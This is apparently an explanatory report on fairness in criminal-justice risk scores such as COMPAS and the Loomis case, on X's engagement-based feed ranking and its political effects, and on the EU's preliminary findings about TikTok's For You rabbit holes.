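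For example, if reoffenders score 60% on average and everyone else averages 40%, the overall average in group A, where half of people reoffend, is 50%, which is consistent with calibration. In group B, where only 30% reoffend, the same scores would give an overall average of 46%, which is too high for them to be calibrated.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their theorem applies to any method of estimating risk, so a judge who estimates risk without software faces the same conflict.

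### The moral choice between the measures

Mathematics shows that courts must give something up, but not what. Each measure protects people from a different kind of unfairness.

The case for equal error rates starts with the person who would not have reoffended. As Kleinberg and colleagues put it, such people have done nothing to warrant a higher score than their counterparts in another group. If a flag leads to jail, harmless members of one group pay more for public safety than harmless members of the other. Chouldechova measures this with a simple policy that gives everyone with a flag a longer penalty and everyone else a shorter one. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the two groups' average penalties is:

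(longer penalty − shorter penalty) × (false positive rate in A − false positive rate in B)

If a flag means a year in jail and no flag means release, harmless people in group A spend an average of 4.8 months in jail, and those in group B spend 2.1 months.

The case for calibration is that courts should treat people with the same risk alike. If a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for one race and 45% for another, a judge would have to take race into account to use the score properly. If courts set separate cutoffs by race, they might detain one defendant and release another with the same risk, purely because of race. False positive rates also depend on who else is in the group. Suppose police began arresting 500 more people from group A who would never reoffend, and the score correctly rated all of them low risk. The group's false positive rate would fall from 40% to 20%, but this would not help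 any of the 200 people wrongly flagged as high risk.

The two measures suit different purposes. Calibration is a reasonable minimum for a score, since a number that means different things for different people misleads its readers. Error rates are more useful for judging the policy built on the score, which a court can change. If a flag meant a month in jail instead of a year, the gap in average jail time between harmless people in the two groups would fall from 2.7 months to about a week, even with the same score. If a flag led to help instead of punishment, the complaint would be about the people the score missed. As with the melanoma detector, acceptability can change while performance stays the same.

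UK law does not simply adopt either measure. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) explains that unequal predictions are not enough to show unlawful discrimination, partly because the law recognises some true differences between people as legitimate. But treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race is direct discrimination, even if the groups' risks differ. That would probably count against separate cutoffs by race.

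### Arrest as a record of offending

Both sides of the Broward County dispute measured reoffending by arrests, but many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, tests of a score's fairness may be misleading.

Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups commit another offence, and police arrest 75% of the offenders in one group but only 50% in the other. The recorded base rates will be 30% and 20%. A score can predict these arrests with perfect calibration and still wrongly suggest that the first group is more dangerous. The false positive rates will also be wrong, because some people counted as wrongly flagged did reoffend.

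This is the same kind of fault as using medical bills to measure need, but it is harder to correct. Researchers could check the health score against blood tests, whereas undetected crime has no comparable record. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) put more trust in outcomes that depend less on policing, such as whether a defendant appears in court. That is a good reason to prefer them for bail decisions, but a court cannot use them to predict who will commit a violent crime. No one knows how much unequal policing distorts the Broward County figures.

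### Secrecy and individual treatment in *State v. Loomis*

Defendants could be unable to challenge a score even if it satisfied every statistical measure of fairness. Wisconsin's highest court considered this problem in the case of Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied involvement and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The sentencing judge cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation. The judge sentenced him to a total of 11 years, six of them in confinement.

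Loomis argued that using the scores violated the right to due process, partly because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighed the factors. The court answered that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, could check its 21 listed questions and answers about criminal history, and could argue that the scores were wrong. This lets a defendant correct a wrong number of arrests, but not show that the formula gives arrests too much weight. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem" in the case. The court had refused a brief from Northpointe explaining the tool.

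The defendant also invoked the right to an individual sentence. COMPAS compares a defendant with data on similar people, so it can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision would score medium or high for violence even if they had never committed a violent offence. The court accepted that a sentence determined by the score would raise due process problems, but held that judges could consider the score alongside other evidence.

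Loomis also objected that COMPAS took gender into account. The court held that this made the scores more accurate, which benefited defendants too. In the Broward County data, for example, 47.5% of women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. But courts do not always accept accuracy as a justification. Sargeant and Magnusson note that European insurers could use sex to assess risk until 2012, when a ruling by the European Court of Justice stopped them from charging men and women different premiums on that basis.

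In July 2016 the court upheld the sentence and set limits on future use of the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing the scores must include warnings to judges about the method's secrecy, its reliance on group data, the concerns about minority defendants and the lack of a validation study in Wisconsin.

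The Supreme Court of Wisconsin gave another reason for caution, which is that a sentence is also meant to punish and deter. The risk that someone will commit future crimes is a poor measure of how much punishment they deserve, so better predictions would not make COMPAS suitable for deciding that.

The limits may be hard to enforce because an appeal court can't easily check what influenced a decision. The sentencing judge cited the COMPAS scores when ruling out probation, but later said that the sentence would have been the same without them. The higher court concluded that the judge had given the scores "little or no weight".

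### How judges use the scores

Risk scores appear to have changed courtroom decisions less than their supporters or critics expected. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and they find no sign that judges generally rely on them too much.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, and a formula then turns these estimates into a bail recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen share of hearings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases.

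The judge agreed with the tool in 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 76% after seeing it. But the share of defendants who had to pay cash bail was almost the same, 25.2% without the recommendation and 25.6% with it. The rate of wrong decisions did not change significantly either. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and always following its recommendations would have produced more errors, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble.

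The trial also found no significant effect on error rates by race. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found no substantial effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions, but found some indication that the tool widened the gap between men and women. These results come from one county, and a bail decision does not always lead to detention because some defendants pay bail and go home.

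If other judges respond the same way, unequal false positive rates do less damage than one would expect from the Broward County table. But the case for using the scores is also weaker, because a tool that hardly affects decisions cannot do much to improve public safety or reduce the number of people in jail.

Less rigorous studies are slightly more favourable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in both imprisonment and reoffending, though more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Another review, of 21 articles, found little evidence that the tools affected racial groups differently. Simulations in which an algorithm makes the decisions show much larger gains, but algorithms do not make the decisions in real courts. Drawing on reforms in New Orleans and in Lucas County, Ohio, the Center for Justice Innovation's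 *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026) reports that reducing the use of jail can strengthen public safety. The reforms combined a risk assessment tool with other measures, such as sending people to treatment instead of jail, so the results cannot show how much the tool contributed.

Judges' reasons for departing from the scores help explain the modest effects. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises a study by Stevenson and Doleac of felony sentencing in Virginia. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time. The expected gains in public safety did not appear. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges also tended to give Black defendants longer sentences than the tool advised. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*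 (2026) cites the study's warning that removing bias from a score does not necessarily remove bias from the decisions judges make with that score.

In a study of 62 judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, a minority made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people facing charges of violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address was a poor predictor of whether someone would miss court or reoffend.

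## Ranking posts by predicted engagement on Twitter and X

Twitter, which became X in July 2023, ranks posts mainly by how likely each user is to like them, reply to them or engage in some other way. These scores directly determine what people see, unlike risk scores, which a judge can overrule. Ranking by engagement keeps people on the platform longer, but users liked the political posts it selected less than those in a chronological feed, and a large experiment found that it shifted some people's political views.

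### The ranking formula

Twitter released much of its recommendation code in March 2023. As Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe it, the system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts each time a user opened the "For You" feed, around half of them from accounts the user followed. A neural network predicted how likely the user was to take each of ten actions on a post. The system then multiplied each probability (p) by a weight (w) and added up the results:

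Score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀

Twitter kept the weights outside the code and published them separately. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, no major platform had done this before. These were the weights in April 2023:

| Predicted action by the user | Weight |
|---|---|
| Likes the post | 0.5 |
| Retweets it | 1 |
| Replies to it | 13.5 |
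| Replies, and the author engages with the reply | 75 |
| Opens the author's profile and likes or replies to a post | 12 |
| Opens the conversation and likes or replies to a post | 11 |
| Opens the conversation and stays for two minutes or more | 10 |
| Watches at least half of the video | 0.005 |
| Asks to see less of this, or mutes or blocks the author | −74 |
| Reports the post | −369 |

Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists most of these figures, and *X just open sourced its algorithm* gives the one for reports.

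Suppose three posts compete for the top of one user's feed. The posts and percentages are invented, and any prediction not in the table is zero.

| Post | Like | Retweet | Reply | See less, mute or block | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a sunset | 40% | 4% | 1% | 0% | 0.375 |
| Explanation of the city budget | 20% | 10% | 2% | 0% | 0.47 |
| Insult aimed at the user's party | 4% | 2% | 10% | 0.5% | 1.02 |

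The insult's score is 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 + 0.10 × 13.5 − 0.005 × 74 = 1.02. It ranks first, although it is the post this user is least likely to like and the only one they might ask to see less of. If the weight on replies were 5 instead of 13.5, the scores would be 0.29, 0.30 and 0.17, and the insult would rank last.

Both rankings use the same predictions. Li and Gao draw a general distinction between forecasting how users will react and the platform's judgement of how much each reaction is worth. More accurate forecasts would not correct a bad set of weights.

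A reply has 27 times the weight of a like, but replies are much rarer, so a high chance of a like can still matter more than a small chance of a reply. The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to counts of what other people have done. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that a single report therefore does not cancel out hundreds of likes.

X still ranks posts by a weighted sum, but the details keep changing. By August 2026 it had cut the weight on replies to 5, and JOPR counts about sixty predicted actions in the code from that month. A bonus raises the reply weight to 20 for original posts when the author and the user follow each other. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an X user named Mick describes labels in the December 2026 code for posts that fish for replies. A labelled post would get no credit for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm that X had switched this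 on. The experiments below tested earlier versions.

### What users do and what they say they want

Engagement-based ranking relies on revealed preferences, meaning what people's behaviour suggests they want. Stated preferences are what people say they want when asked. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in a February 2023 audit of Twitter.

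The 806 participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts from their algorithmic feed before they could read them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts each participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all these posts in random order, including what emotions the author expressed, how the post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

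The table shows how the algorithmic posts differed from the chronological ones. The differences are given in standard deviations, which measure how widely the ratings of chronological posts were spread.

| Rating by the participant | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

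If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average algorithmic post angrier than about 68% of chronological posts. A difference of 0.06 would make it more welcome than about 52% of them, where 50% would mean no difference.

The algorithm also selected posts that were more partisan and more hostile to the out-group, meaning the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Participants felt worse about their own out-group after reading the algorithm's political posts than after reading the chronological ones. The results were similar when Milli and colleagues used the language model GPT-4, rather than the participants, to judge the posts.

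Users in the audit slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, but the algorithm clearly failed on political posts. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they judged twenty posts one by one, which is unlike scrolling through a feed.

Twitter's internal experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed than with the chronological one. The system can increase time spent while choosing political posts that people would rather not see, because an action does not reveal the reason for it. A user who replies to an insult may want more posts like it or may only want to answer that one, and the formula counts the reply in the post's favor in both cases. Predicting every reply correctly would not solve this problem, just as perfect predictions of medical spending would still be an inaccurate measure of how ill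 patients were.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, give some evidence that users' replies match their values less well than their likes and reposts do. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, reports that the team surveyed 715 American X users about nineteen basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used an AI model to identify those values in their feeds. The accounts people followed generally matched their values, but the algorithm tended to promote posts that conflicted with them. Users' likes and reposts generally fitted their values, but Democrats' replies went slightly against their stated values on average.

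Epstein and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which users argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not change the weight on replies to see whether the feed improved. A mismatch between a user's values and those in a post is also weaker evidence of failure than the user saying "no" to the post, because people sometimes want to read views they reject.

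### The trouble with giving users what they ask for

An obvious fix is to rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the roughly twenty posts they had already collected for each participant. They scored a post 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant did not want to see more like it. The ten highest-scoring posts formed the new feed, with ties broken at random.

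These feeds were less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-based feed. The drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer posts by people on the other political side. The feeds contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. They did not significantly change how readers felt about either side compared with the engagement-based feed.

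For example, suppose a user's candidate posts include a civil argument and an insult from each side, and the user says they want to see only the two posts from their own side. A ranking by stated preferences keeps the insult from the user's side and removes both the insult and the civil argument from the other side. The user gets what they asked for, but the people they disagree with still get insulted and lose a chance to be heard.

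This may be particular to politics. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own group. People may often favor their own race by reflex and reject that preference on reflection, whereas many people would defend preferring their own political side.

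The simulation drew from only about twenty posts, half of them already selected for engagement. A platform can draw from far more, perhaps including more civil posts from the other side. Milli and colleagues also tried a version that broke ties in favour of posts without out-group hostility. It greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. This version seems better, but it adds a goal that the users did not state.

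Users could instead set general priorities. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let people choose how much weight their feed gives to each of several basic values. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people used these controls to produce feeds that matched their values and differed substantially from engagement-based ones. The controls are a better way to learn what users value than counting their replies, but someone who gives high weight to their own traditions may still see less of other people's.

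### Effects on political opinions

Milli and colleagues measured reactions to individual posts, and those reactions could fade within minutes. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether weeks of exposure to a feed change opinions. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active X users in the United States to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and paid them to stay on it. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

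Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off. The table gives both effects in standard deviations, relative to people who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
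|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policies and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the first two effects of switching on the algorithm were statistically significant. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not switch. Those who switched were also more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party loyalties and affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other) did not change.

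The researchers compared the first 100 posts each participant would see on the algorithmic and chronological feeds. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear on the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts about 3% more likely. Posts from political activists were also 27% more likely to appear there, while posts from news organisations were 58% less likely.

People who switched to the algorithm also began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end of the experiment, these users' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. This could explain why switching the algorithm off did not reverse its effects, since people still follow the accounts it led them to.

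That would also help explain an apparently conflicting result from Facebook and Instagram. Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to move some users from the algorithmic to the chronological feed during the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but the researchers found no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

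The null result on Meta's platforms does not rule out an earlier political effect of the feed algorithm that lasted. The Meta study only switched the algorithm off, for people who had probably used it for years. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on affected attitudes, but they found no effect from switching it off.

The X experiment cannot show that there was one either. The platforms differ in content, and X's algorithm may reflect its owner's preferences. Even on X, the people who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from everyone else in ways the researchers did not measure, such as wanting more control. Reweighting the sample to match the two groups on age, education and other known characteristics did not remove the asymmetry. The opinion changes also seem to have come mostly from Republicans and independents.

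The shift could have occurred without X's engineers intending to promote conservatism. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), regards it as a possible by-product of ranking for engagement, since the most engaging political content at that time and place was conservative. On this view, the same formula could favour the left in another country. An earlier study found that the algorithm prioritised right-wing content in 2016, well before Elon Musk bought the platform, which gives this explanation some support.

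Changing someone's mind is not in itself harmful, and newspapers do it openly. The ranking seems objectionable because users did not choose to have their news sources rearranged and probably did not notice it. This objection would still partly apply if the formula were apolitical, because the company can foresee the effect once researchers have measured it.

### Re-ranking hostile posts

Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) instead isolated the effect of one kind of post. During the 2024 US election campaign, the researchers used a browser extension they had built to re-rank the For You feed as people used it, without X's cooperation.

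A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of them. After three days with their normal feeds, some participants had hostile posts pushed far down their feeds for a week, and others had extra ones inserted. Two control groups kept the usual ranking. Altogether, 1,256 people finished the study.

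Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group afterwards, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation, a comparison that makes a small effect sound large. The 95% confidence interval for the warming ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and the study could not establish whether the warming would last. Anger and sadness also changed while people were using the feed, but not in the survey afterwards.

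The experiment found no significant effect on time spent, replies, reposts or likes. Hostile political posts also attracted no more engagement than moderate political ones. If these results hold across a whole platform, X could show fewer hostile posts at little commercial cost, although a study of this size could have missed a small loss.

This result is compatible with the finding that X's algorithm had no effect on polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues cut people's exposure to hostile posts by 91%, whereas switching between X's two feeds is a much less targeted change.

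Bridging-based ranking would avoid the need to define hostility. It promotes posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. Suppose 70% of left-wing readers and 6% of right-wing readers approve of one post, and 35% of each group approve of another. If the groups are the same size, the first post has more approval overall (38% against 35%). A system that scores posts by approval in the less favourable group would rank the second post higher, because it scores 35% and the first scores 6%.

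X uses this idea for Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers add to misleading posts. A note appears only if people who have tended to disagree in the past rate it helpful. There is less evidence about ranking whole feeds this way. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) mentions bridging only as a possible remedy. Ranking feeds by bridging could bury an accurate but unwelcome claim, such as a minority's complaint about how the majority treats it.

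### Harm to users and harm to others

Some of these objections concern effects on users. They may lose time to posts they did not want or feel angrier than they otherwise would, and TikTok's feed has raised more serious concerns about repeated exposure to harmful material. A better measure of what users want would help a great deal with these problems. On X, users can also switch to the chronological feed, though by then the algorithm may have influenced which accounts they follow.

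Other objections concern people who had no say in the user's choice of feed. A user may enjoy a feed full of insults aimed at the other party, but the people insulted do not. In the simulation by Milli and colleagues, ranking posts by users' stated preferences left hostility towards the other side almost unchanged, so matching the feed more closely to what users want would not have answered this objection.

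The effects can also reach people who don't use X. About 21% of American adults use it, according to survey figures that the philosopher Belén Laspra cites in the Science Media Centre Spain article. But journalists and politicians bring what they read on X into newspapers and parliaments. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed only X users, so nobody knows how far the shift in opinion spread beyond them.

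False information is another harm that users can spread while enjoying their feeds. Li and Gao simulated Twitter's formula on posts about the 2024 US election, treating a post as low-credibility if it linked to an unreliable site. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up an average of 33% of engagement for low-credibility tweets and 46% for high-credibility ones. Low-credibility tweets got a larger share of their engagement from likes and retweets. Because the formula adds together the predictions for each type of engagement, enough predicted likes and retweets can compensate for a lack of predicted replies.

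Changing the weights did little to help in the simulation and sometimes made things worse. A threshold that held a post back unless the model also predicted enough replies and quotes reduced the exposure of low-credibility posts without lowering total engagement. Li and Gao regard replies and quotes as more thoughtful than one-click reactions.

However, the threshold might favor the confrontations that Epstein and colleagues found in replies. The insult in the invented example would pass most easily because it has the highest chance of a reply. A platform that adopted the threshold to limit misinformation could therefore promote more abuse, so it would have to measure both.

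Outsiders have limited ways to check how a platform handles such trade-offs. The European Union requires very large platforms to assess the risks their recommender systems pose to elections and public debate. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the code that X published in 2025 from the finished feed back to its sources. They found 13 places where the code depended on models, services, lists or settings that X had not released, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

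## TikTok's For You feed and repeated harmful content

TikTok opens on its For You feed, an endless stream of short videos that an algorithm picks for each user. X's formula relies mainly on deliberate actions such as replies, but TikTok's also uses how long people watch, a signal they give without deciding to. In November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that the feed can harm people by showing them too many similar videos, even if each is harmless on its own. TikTok rejects the findings.

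### How viewing time narrows a feed

Suppose 5% of the videos in a user's feed are about sadness. The user watches these for 30 seconds on average and all other videos for 10 seconds. The algorithm sends videos in batches of 100, and a topic's share of each new batch equals its share of the viewing time in the previous batch. In the first batch, the 5 sad videos take up 150 seconds and the other 95 take up 950, so sad videos make up 150 / 1,100, or about 14%, of the second batch.

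| Batch | Sad videos | Share of viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14% |
| 2 | 14% | 32% |
| 3 | 32% | 59% |
| 4 | 59% | 81% |
| 5 | 81% | 93% |

The ratio of sad videos to others triples with every batch because the user watches the sad ones three times as long. A smaller difference in watch time has the same effect more slowly. If the user watched sad videos only 10% longer than others, sad videos would make up half the feed after 31 batches, or 3,100 videos.

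This user never asked for sad videos and may not enjoy them. Viewing time, like a reply on X, does not show a person's reasons. Someone may keep watching a video because it describes their own troubles or because it upsets them. TikTok's actual system also uses other signals, such as likes, and tries to vary the feed, so the feed may not narrow this quickly.

### The Commission's preliminary findings

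The case rests on two articles of the EU's Digital Services Act, which Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the risks they create, including how the design of their recommender systems contributes. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* that TikTok appeared to have met neither requirement. It was most concerned about repeated videos on sadness, isolation and body image, and about their effect on minors and vulnerable adults.

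*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, examined about 20,000 videos, and consulted specialists in mental health and system design. They chose to focus on videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including examples from trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". One official called this the "least harmful" category. Officials stressed that they were not asking TikTok to remove content. They described the case as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

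The Commission is keeping its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them. As a result, outsiders cannot yet judge how investigators classified the videos or how often ordinary users saw long runs of them.

The findings are not final, because TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms them, it could fine TikTok up to 6% of its global annual turnover. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gave users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see, according to a statement quoted in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). In *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts this as the fifth preliminary finding in the TikTok case and complains that the company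 has so far escaped far-reaching consequences.

### Why checking each video misses the problem

The Commission's claim concerns the effect of seeing hundreds or thousands of videos of the same kind, whereas content moderation usually involves checking whether a particular video breaks a rule. One video about a strict diet may be useful or just uninteresting, but five hundred in a fortnight could make extreme dieting look normal and leave little room for anything else. If so, a system that checks recommendations one at a time could approve every one of them and still harm the user.

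According to Isola, TikTok acknowledges in its 2025 risk assessment that repeatedly viewing what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm people's well-being even if every video follows the rules. But TikTok rated this risk only as part of a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use and social comparison. It rated the category medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

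The lower rating was based partly on the number of videos TikTok had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that those figures do not measure whether users still get one permitted video after another on the same theme. Even a moderation system with perfect precision and recall would leave these videos up. To measure the problem, TikTok would have to track how many of a user's last 100 videos share a theme, how long this continues and whether the videos become more extreme. Its report contains little about any of these.

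### Why the Commission judged the safeguards ineffective

TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which is meant to prevent runs of similar videos on themes that could become harmful when repeated. The Commission found that dispersion did not reduce repetition enough. TikTok does not state in its risk assessment how much repetition the system allows. This limit matters because, in the example above, a rule against showing two sad videos in a row would still let them fill half the feed.

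Users can also refresh their feed or press "not interested" on a video, but officials told reporters that refreshing helps only briefly and that the button stops working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something.

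Suppose the user in the example presses "not interested" during the fifth batch, and this halves the ratio of sad videos to others, reducing the share of sad videos from 81% to 68%. If the user still watches sad videos three times as long as others, their share rises to 86% in the following batch, so the button reduces it for only one batch.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make the controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. Without viewing time, the share of sad videos in the example would stay at 5% unless the user asked for more. But most people probably use the controls rarely, so TikTok would have less information about their tastes and might recommend duller videos.

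Letting users state what they want to see is a more promising remedy on TikTok than on X, where ranking by stated preferences left hostility towards the other political side almost unchanged. A rabbit hole on TikTok mainly harms the user, who therefore has a reason to want to get out, though some users may not want to. A person with an eating disorder might ask for weight-loss videos, and showing them could make the illness worse. A firm limit on repetition would protect that person better, but it would also apply to someone who is grieving and finds comfort in other people's stories. Even with better information about users' preferences, TikTok would have to decide how far to protect people from their own choices.

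### The safety change TikTok withheld

On 4 August 2026, Bloomberg reported on a confidential TikTok document from March 2023. The document emerged in litigation and remains under a court seal, so the public knows it only through such reporting. Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment*, summarises the main points. TikTok had developed a change to its algorithm to break up streams of harmful content, but switched it off for 10% of US users, about 15 million people, who served as a control group. The document describes the decision as a "delicate balance" between safety and the ability to measure the effect on daily active users and other core metrics. (Martin's later article wrongly dates Bloomberg's report to the previous year and describes the control group as a tenth of all TikTok users.)

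The control group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York whose account TikTok's system randomly selected on 25 January 2022. He died by suicide the following month. The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users "by design"* reports that TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. It classed 73% of them as permitted videos on sad or troubled themes, and almost 10% as violations of its rules. Removing all the rule-breaking videos would have left about 5,500 videos on those permitted themes, or 81% of the remainder.

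None of this proves that the feed caused Nasca's death or that the safety change would have prevented it. It is also unclear how much protection the control group lost. Withholding TikTok's measures against repetition made little difference if they were as weak then as the Commission says they are now, but was more serious if they worked well.

TikTok says the test was routine and it has since refined its testing. This defence has some merit, because comparing users with and without a change is the best way to find out whether it works. A company that never did so could leave everyone with a useless safeguard. Before the change existed, nobody had its protection. Medical researchers also withhold new treatments from control groups, normally on the condition that experts are unsure which group will do better.

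TikTok's test probably did not meet this condition. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* notes that companies such as Google usually try a new feature on a small group first. TikTok gave this one to 90% of users, which suggests that it already expected the change to be an improvement. If so, it mainly still had to learn how much the change would reduce engagement. That is a legitimate business question, but answering it is a poor reason to leave children without a safeguard.

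The test was also much larger and longer than it seems to have needed to be. TikTok's own review recommended a control group of less than 1% of users and a test of seven days, instead of up to a year. Suppose 60% of users open the app on a given day. A control group of 1.5 million would be enough to measure that share to within about 0.08 percentage points. Fifteen million people for a year amounts to more than 400 times as many days without protection as 1.8 million people for a week. (The review put a 1% group at 1.8 million or more.)

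A former leader of a TikTok trust and safety team told Bloomberg that such tests are common, but that this control group was too large and should have excluded minors and content such as suicide videos. The people in the test had also not consented to it. Two US senators wrote in a letter to TikTok (2026) that the company had announced in December 2021 that it was testing ways to avoid clusters of similar content, but had not disclosed that it would withhold the protection from millions of people. Van de Poel's framework for experiments on society requires that people can influence an experiment and withdraw from it, which they cannot do if they don't know about it. The senators asked whether TikTok had assessed the risks to minors beforehand and whether it still runs such experiments on them.

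### The dispute over mental harm

TikTok told the US Congress in 2023 that it did not believe use of the platform had caused suicides. Researchers disagree about how much social media harms mental health, and few studies isolate the effect of the For You feed.

Some experiments do find harm. In *#ForYou?*, Blackburn and Hogg (2024) randomly assigned 273 young women to watch either pro-anorexia or neutral TikTok videos for less than eight minutes. Body satisfaction fell more among those who watched the pro-anorexia videos. This is good evidence that such videos can affect people quickly, but not that the effect lasts or that milder videos have the same effect when repeated. In the re-ranking experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, the effects on anger and sadness did not appear in the later survey.

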